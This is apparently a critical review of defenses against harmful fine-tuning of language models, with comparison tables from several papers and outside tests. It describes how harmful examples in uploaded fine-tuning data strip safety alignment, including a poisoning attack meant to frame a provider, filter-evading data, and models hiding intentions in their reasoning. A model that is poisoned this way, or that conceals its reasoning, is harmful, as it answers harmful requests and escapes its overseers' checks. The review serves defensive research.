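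Their answer is to wait until training is over and then prune the weights that matter most for harmful output. Antidote gives each weight $w_j$ a score over a set $D$ of harmful examples:

$$s_j=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X\in D}|w_j|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$$

$X_j$ is the input that the weight multiplies when the model processes example $X$. A weight of 0.5 whose typical input has size 4 scores 2.0, and a weight of 2 whose typical input has size 0.1 scores 0.2. Engineers normally use this score, called Wanda, to compress models by removing the lowest-scoring weights. Antidote removes the highest-scoring ones, by default the top 20%. It is meant to work with any learning rate or number of epochs because it depends only on the finished weights.

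The results support a weaker claim. On GSM8K with 20% harmful data, these were the harmful scores at the two extremes:

| Defense | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate | 1 epoch | 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 79.8% | 76.5% | 78.7% |
| Lisa | 52.3% | 77.3% | 55.4% | 75.0% |
| Antidote | 53.5% | 68.8% | 61.5% | 63.6% |

The number of epochs barely affects Antidote's harmful score, but the score still rises by 15 points as the learning rate increases. Pruning also reduces accuracy. The paper's text gives the average loss in the learning-rate test as 0.38 points, but calculating it from the paper's table gives about 3.5.

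Another test casts doubt on the idea that Antidote works by finding specifically harmful weights. When Huang and colleagues scored the weights on harmless customer data, the harmful score after pruning averaged 68.5%, only slightly higher than the 67.4% they got using harmful examples. Much of the benefit may come from removing heavily used weights of any kind.

The method's scoring and pruning steps took about two and a half minutes per model and did not raise peak memory use.

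Lockdown, Huang's federated defense, also ends by setting suspect weights to zero, but its server chooses them by a vote among clients. A provider with a single fine-tuned model has no such votes, so it can use the Wanda score instead. Huang and colleagues credit the idea to research on model compression, so the connection to Lockdown is again an inference. The Lisa paper does cite Lockdown as a source of insights for work on harmful fine-tuning, but only in general terms.

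### Results across the four papers

All four papers tested Llama2-7B on SST2 with 10% harmful data. Each cell gives the harmful score and then the fine-tune accuracy, in percent:

| Defense | *Vaccine* (1,000 examples) | *Lisa* (5,000 examples) | *Antidote* (5,000 examples) | *Booster* (1,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 / 94.4 | 51.6 / 95.0 | 79.0 / 95.1 | 33.7 / 93.1 |
| Vaccine | 48.2 / 93.8 | 52.7 / 94.3 | 80.0 / 94.0 | 28.3 / 93.7 |
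| Lisa | not tested | 40.2 / 94.8 | 64.8 / 93.6 | 23.7 / 92.3 |
| Antidote | not tested | not tested | 61.2 / 93.1 | not tested |
| Booster | not tested | not tested | not tested | 8.3 / 93.2 |
| EWC | 50.6 / 86.8 | 41.8 / 11.6 | not tested | not tested |
| VLGuard | 54.4 / 94.6 | 43.9 / 95.2 | not tested | not tested |
| RepNoise | not tested | not tested | 79.5 / 94.8 | 32.1 / 93.0 |
| LDIFS | not tested | not tested | 68.8 / 93.7 | not tested |

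(LDIFS keeps a model's internal features close to those of the aligned model.)

Scores in different columns are not directly comparable. The undefended scores in the first row range from 33.7% to 79.0%, even though the model, task and harmful ratio are the same. The papers differ in how much alignment data they used and how many examples the customer uploaded, and the Antidote experiments used ten times the learning rate of the others.

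Compared with no defense in the same column, Vaccine helped when the customer uploaded 1,000 examples and did nothing with 5,000. Lisa lowered the score by 10 to 14 points each time. Antidote did a little better than Lisa in the one direct comparison, though its model still gave harmful answers to 61% of harmful prompts. Booster lowered the score by 25 points, by far the largest drop, but in the mildest setting. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of examples to 2,500, Booster's score rose to 50.9%, compared with 75.3% for no defense. These figures come from small models from 2023 and 2024, and they are weak evidence of how the same methods would do on current models.

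### Later co-authored defenses

Other people led all of Huang's later defenses, which together cover all three stages. Panacea (2025) acts after fine-tuning, like Antidote, but perturbs the weights instead of setting some of them to zero. Surgery (2026) acts during fine-tuning by steering the model's attention heads. Pharmacist (2025) trains a selector to rank alignment examples, so the provider can align the model on a smaller and better set. CTRAP (2026) also acts during alignment, by building a trap for attackers into the model.

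## Huang's position on harmful fine-tuning and outside tests of his defenses

These defenses are worth using only if harmful fine-tuning is a real problem for providers. In their 2024 survey, Huang and his regular co-authors at Georgia Tech argue that it is, because providers train on data they don't control, and a small share of harmful examples undoes safety alignment while barely affecting the customer's task. They add that moderation filters miss some of the harmful data and that repeating alignment after every job is too expensive. They conclude that providers need defenses built into training, possibly at several stages. A question-and-answer appendix includes responses to some of the objections.

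### Why anyone would attack a hosted model

The customer chooses the data, and therefore the share of harmful examples in it, and the provider controls everything else. Customers have no obvious reason to sabotage a model they are paying for, and Huang and colleagues think that most cases are accidents, in which a customer collects harmful examples along with useful ones and can't separate them. But they also describe a deliberate attack meant to frame the provider, in which the customer poisons the model, prompts it for harmful answers and uses them as evidence. They argue that the provider can't deny liability, because it hosts the model, and might have to shut the service down. They cite California's SB 1047 as an example of coming regulation, though the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

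The liability argument seems weak, since a provider that keeps the uploaded file can show where the harmful behavior came from. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, give a simpler motive: someone may want to use the compromised model for malicious purposes. A model that nobody can download can be fine-tuned only through the provider's service.

The appendix also gives two reasons why the survey concentrates on hosted models instead of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and retrain. The first is that a provider isn't clearly responsible for a model that someone else retrains and runs. This reason is weakened by another appendix, according to which the publisher is partly liable for not filtering harmful text out of the original training data. The second, stronger reason is that defense is very hard when the attacker controls the whole training process. An attacker could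 even present an unrelated broken model as a fine-tuned version of the provider's.

### How much damage a small harmful share does

In the survey's own test, Llama2-7B's harmful score rose substantially as the share of harmful data in the fine-tuning set increased, but its accuracy on SST2 hardly changed, so a provider that checked only accuracy would not notice the damage.

Nguyen and colleagues at Monash University in Australia found a more gradual effect on GSM8K. With 1,000 examples and no defense, the harmful score was 2.1% on clean data, 10.7% when 5% of the data was harmful and 27.9% when 25% was. Accuracy fell from 12.2% to 10.5%. Fifty harmful examples raised the harmful score about fivefold, but the model still gave harmless answers to about nine in ten harmful prompts.

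A provider could also test a fine-tuned model's safety before releasing it. *GradShield* (2026), by Zhanhao Hu and Xiao Huang of Berkeley (not the Georgia Tech researchers) and colleagues, builds its defense around such a test. The provider fine-tunes the model normally and releases it if it passes. If it fails, the provider removes suspect examples and tries again, rejecting the job if no version passes. The defense depends on a reliable safety test, and the paper excludes backdoors and coded messages, which a test could miss.

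### Moderation filters

A moderation filter is a classifier that screens uploaded data and removes what it judges harmful. Huang and colleagues tested the BeaverTails classifier and found that it missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of benign ones. For 1,000 uploaded examples with a harmful ratio of 0.1, that works out to roughly:

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded | 100 | 900 |
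| Removed | 92 | 33 |
| Kept | 8 | 867 |

They conclude that simple filtering isn't sufficient. But by the same numbers, the filter cuts the harmful share from 10% to about 0.9%. If damage rises with the harmful share, as it did in the Monash test, damage should be much smaller after filtering. The survey's later revision concedes part of this point, noting that OpenAI, Google and other providers adopted filters after the first published attacks and that the basic attack now has limited effect.

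Huang and his coauthors reply that attackers can adapt. Huang led a 2025 paper on attacks that evade moderation filters. Harmless-looking data can also weaken alignment. But Huang acknowledges in his research proposal that attacks designed to evade filters are still less effective than attacks on an unfiltered service.

Better filters may also help. The GradShield filter estimates how training on each example would affect the model, regardless of whether the example looks harmful. It compares the change the example would make to the model's weights with the change that would make the model more likely to refuse a harmful request. It then removes the examples that push hardest in the opposite direction. This kept the share of successful attacks below 6%, and scoring the data takes about as much computation as one extra epoch of training.

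The same classifier produces Huang's harmful scores, so its errors affect his results too, and differences of a point or two between defenses mean little. The survey's appendix describes GPT-4 as an accurate stand-in for human judges, but too expensive for many research groups.

### The cost of repeating alignment

Huang and colleagues reject having the provider realign the model after each customer's fine-tuning. They argue that this would take too much computation because alignment datasets are usually large. Another of Huang's papers suggests that realignment can take little computation, but that the model may lose some of its ability.

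In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They trained their main model, the 32-billion-weight s1.1-32B, for five epochs on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they made, gives a short, fixed piece of reasoning and then a refusal. SafeChain, from another group, gives long reasoning before the answer. Huang and his colleagues measured accuracy on competition math (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of math problems (MATH500).

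| Model | Harmful score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at these problems than before its reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful score but lowered accuracy by seven points. Part of that drop is weak evidence, because AIME24 has only 30 problems and the fall there from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems. The loss in accuracy contradicts the SafeChain paper, which had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some benchmarks.

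Two other reasoning models built from the same base also lost accuracy. SafeChain lowered the GPQA accuracy of one of them, LIMO32B, by eight points without making it safer, as its harmful score rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues call the conflict between reasoning and safety seemingly unavoidable, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They tested only two datasets, both applied after reasoning training, and neither included ordinary problems that might have helped the model retain its reasoning ability.

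Training took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, on eight H200 processors. That weakens the survey's argument that repeating alignment takes a lot of computing, at least for a small alignment dataset. A better argument is that customers might get back a less capable model. *Safety Tax* doesn't test this directly, because its models had not gone through a customer's fine-tuning.

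Later papers have taken up the term. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model $\theta_0$ to the aligned model $\theta$:

$$\text{tax}=\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)-\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)$$

The tax is the fall in performance, so DirectRefusal imposed a tax of 30.9 points on s1.1-32B. SAVeR² is meant to avoid the tax by training on moderately difficult problems with rewards that a program can check. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other remedies, including freezing the weights most important for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing remedies reduce the loss but don't quite eliminate it.

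There is also evidence that strong reasoning and safety can coexist. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), researchers at Huawei compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. They tested finished models, so their results don't show whether alignment had made any of them worse at reasoning.

### Defenses at several stages

In the survey, Huang and colleagues are more tentative about combining defenses from different stages than about the earlier steps. They call it "worth exploring" and expect it to make defenses more robust but also more complex. They decline to say which kinds of defense work best against which attacks, because papers test different attacks on different data. In the proposal, Huang says more confidently that defenses from the three stages can be combined because their designs don't conflict.

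The low harmful score of Booster and Lisa combined supports this, as do the results for Antibody, which acts during both alignment and fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues added Antibody's parts one at a time, using GSM8K with 20% harmful data. The harmful score was 23.9% with no defense and 13.0% with the first alignment change. It fell to 4.4% when they also gave less weight during fine-tuning to examples that the model was more likely to refuse than answer. A second alignment change lowered it to 1.2%.

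### Changes to the survey and Huang's agenda

The October 2024 version of the survey is unusually personal. It opens with a Bible verse about the deceitful heart, and Huang and his co-authors say they are pessimistic about completely solving the problem, because models learn from everything bad that people have written. They also complain of a "miserable submission experience" and believe that some papers in the field were rejected because reviewers misunderstood the setting. They offer the appendix partly so that researchers can cite it when replying to reviewers.

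The later revision, which covers work up to at least February 2026, drops the complaint and the general pessimism, though the authors remain pessimistic about defending open-weight models. The revision keeps the questions and answers, and adds an account of how Huang collected the papers and how that might have biased the selection. The authors write that a defense would fully succeed if a model could learn the harmful examples without becoming harmful on other questions, or if it could not learn them at all. They know of no successful attempt at the first.

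The appendix ranks reinforcement learning from human feedback as the most practical training method to study, followed by fine-tuning all the weights and then LoRA. But Huang tested all four of his main defenses with LoRA, the lowest-ranked of the three, which saves computing power.

The undated research proposal cites work from March 2025, so it was written then or later. Huang sets out three goals: finding stronger attacks to expose hidden risks, building better defenses, and creating a common framework for testing both. He admits that strengthened alignment can still fail against stronger attacks, as the Antidote paper had found with larger learning rates. He also says that existing defenses usually reduce performance on the customer's task significantly. He warns that these failures could matter more as models begin to use tools and control robots. The testing framework would also have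 to deal with models that hide their real intentions in their written reasoning.

### Tests by other groups

Two 2026 papers that share no authors with Huang's papers use his methods as baselines. Both propose rival defenses, and their authors chose the test settings, so the comparisons may favor the new methods. Neither comparison includes Antidote.

The first is *Antibody*. Nguyen and colleagues used a setup close to Huang's, with LoRA, 20% harmful data, and 1,000 examples for most tasks. These are the harmful scores for Llama2-7B, with average accuracy in the last column:

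| Defense | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average harmful score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 34.6% | 23.9% | 39.5% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Vaccine | 44.2% | 39.7% | 23.6% | 55.9% | 40.9% | 60.0% |
| Lisa | 22.9% | 20.9% | 5.9% | 11.4% | 15.3% | 61.0% |
| Booster | 14.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% | 36.9% | 19.0% | 65.2% |
| Antibody | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 24.2% | 7.0% | 63.5% |

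Lisa and Booster perform well in outside tests. Both roughly halve the average harmful score, and Booster also has the highest accuracy. On AlpacaEval, Booster's weak result and Lisa's strong one closely match those Huang reported. Both defenses also help on Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B, though Booster lowers the harmful score on Gemma only from 32.1% to 22.1%.

Vaccine did worse than no defense on average, and on both of the other models. It helped a little on GSM8K when 5% or 10% of the data was harmful, but not when 25% was. This is consistent with Huang's own tests, where Vaccine had a small benefit at high harmful ratios.

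Booster also weakened sharply as the number of epochs or the learning rate increased, as expected from Huang's proposal. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*. They argue that nobody can anticipate every attack, and that defenses that simulate attacks in advance deteriorate sharply as the harmful ratio rises. Two of them, Li Shen and Dacheng Tao, are past co-authors of Huang, so this isn't a fully outside view. The Monash figures support a milder version of the criticism. Booster's harmful score on GSM8K rose from 1.8% with 5% harmful data to 13.5% with 25%, but it was still less than half the undefended score.

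Antibody's first alignment change uses the same update as Booster, except that it adjusts the strength of the penalty at each step instead of keeping it fixed. Antibody derives the update from a different argument, about making the model's loss on harmful examples change little when the weights change.

The second test is much harsher. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), from a team led by researchers at Tsinghua University, assumes an attacker who has the model's weights and retrains all of them. The researchers used Qwen2.5-1.5B, three sets of harmful training data and three safety benchmarks, which makes nine comparisons. Vaccine did worse than ordinary alignment in eight and tied in one. Booster did better in three, but by no more than about three points, which is within the variation between runs. These are the rates of successful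 attack after training on harmful BeaverTails data:

| Defense | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 48.5% | 71.7% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% |
| PATCHER (the new method) | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

Huang and his co-authors designed their defenses mainly for hosted models, so a defense can fail against an attacker with full control of the model and still meet their main goal. But a provider may want to retrain all of a model's weights for a customer, and the survey's appendix ranks that method above LoRA. Vaccine and Booster might not protect a service that does this.
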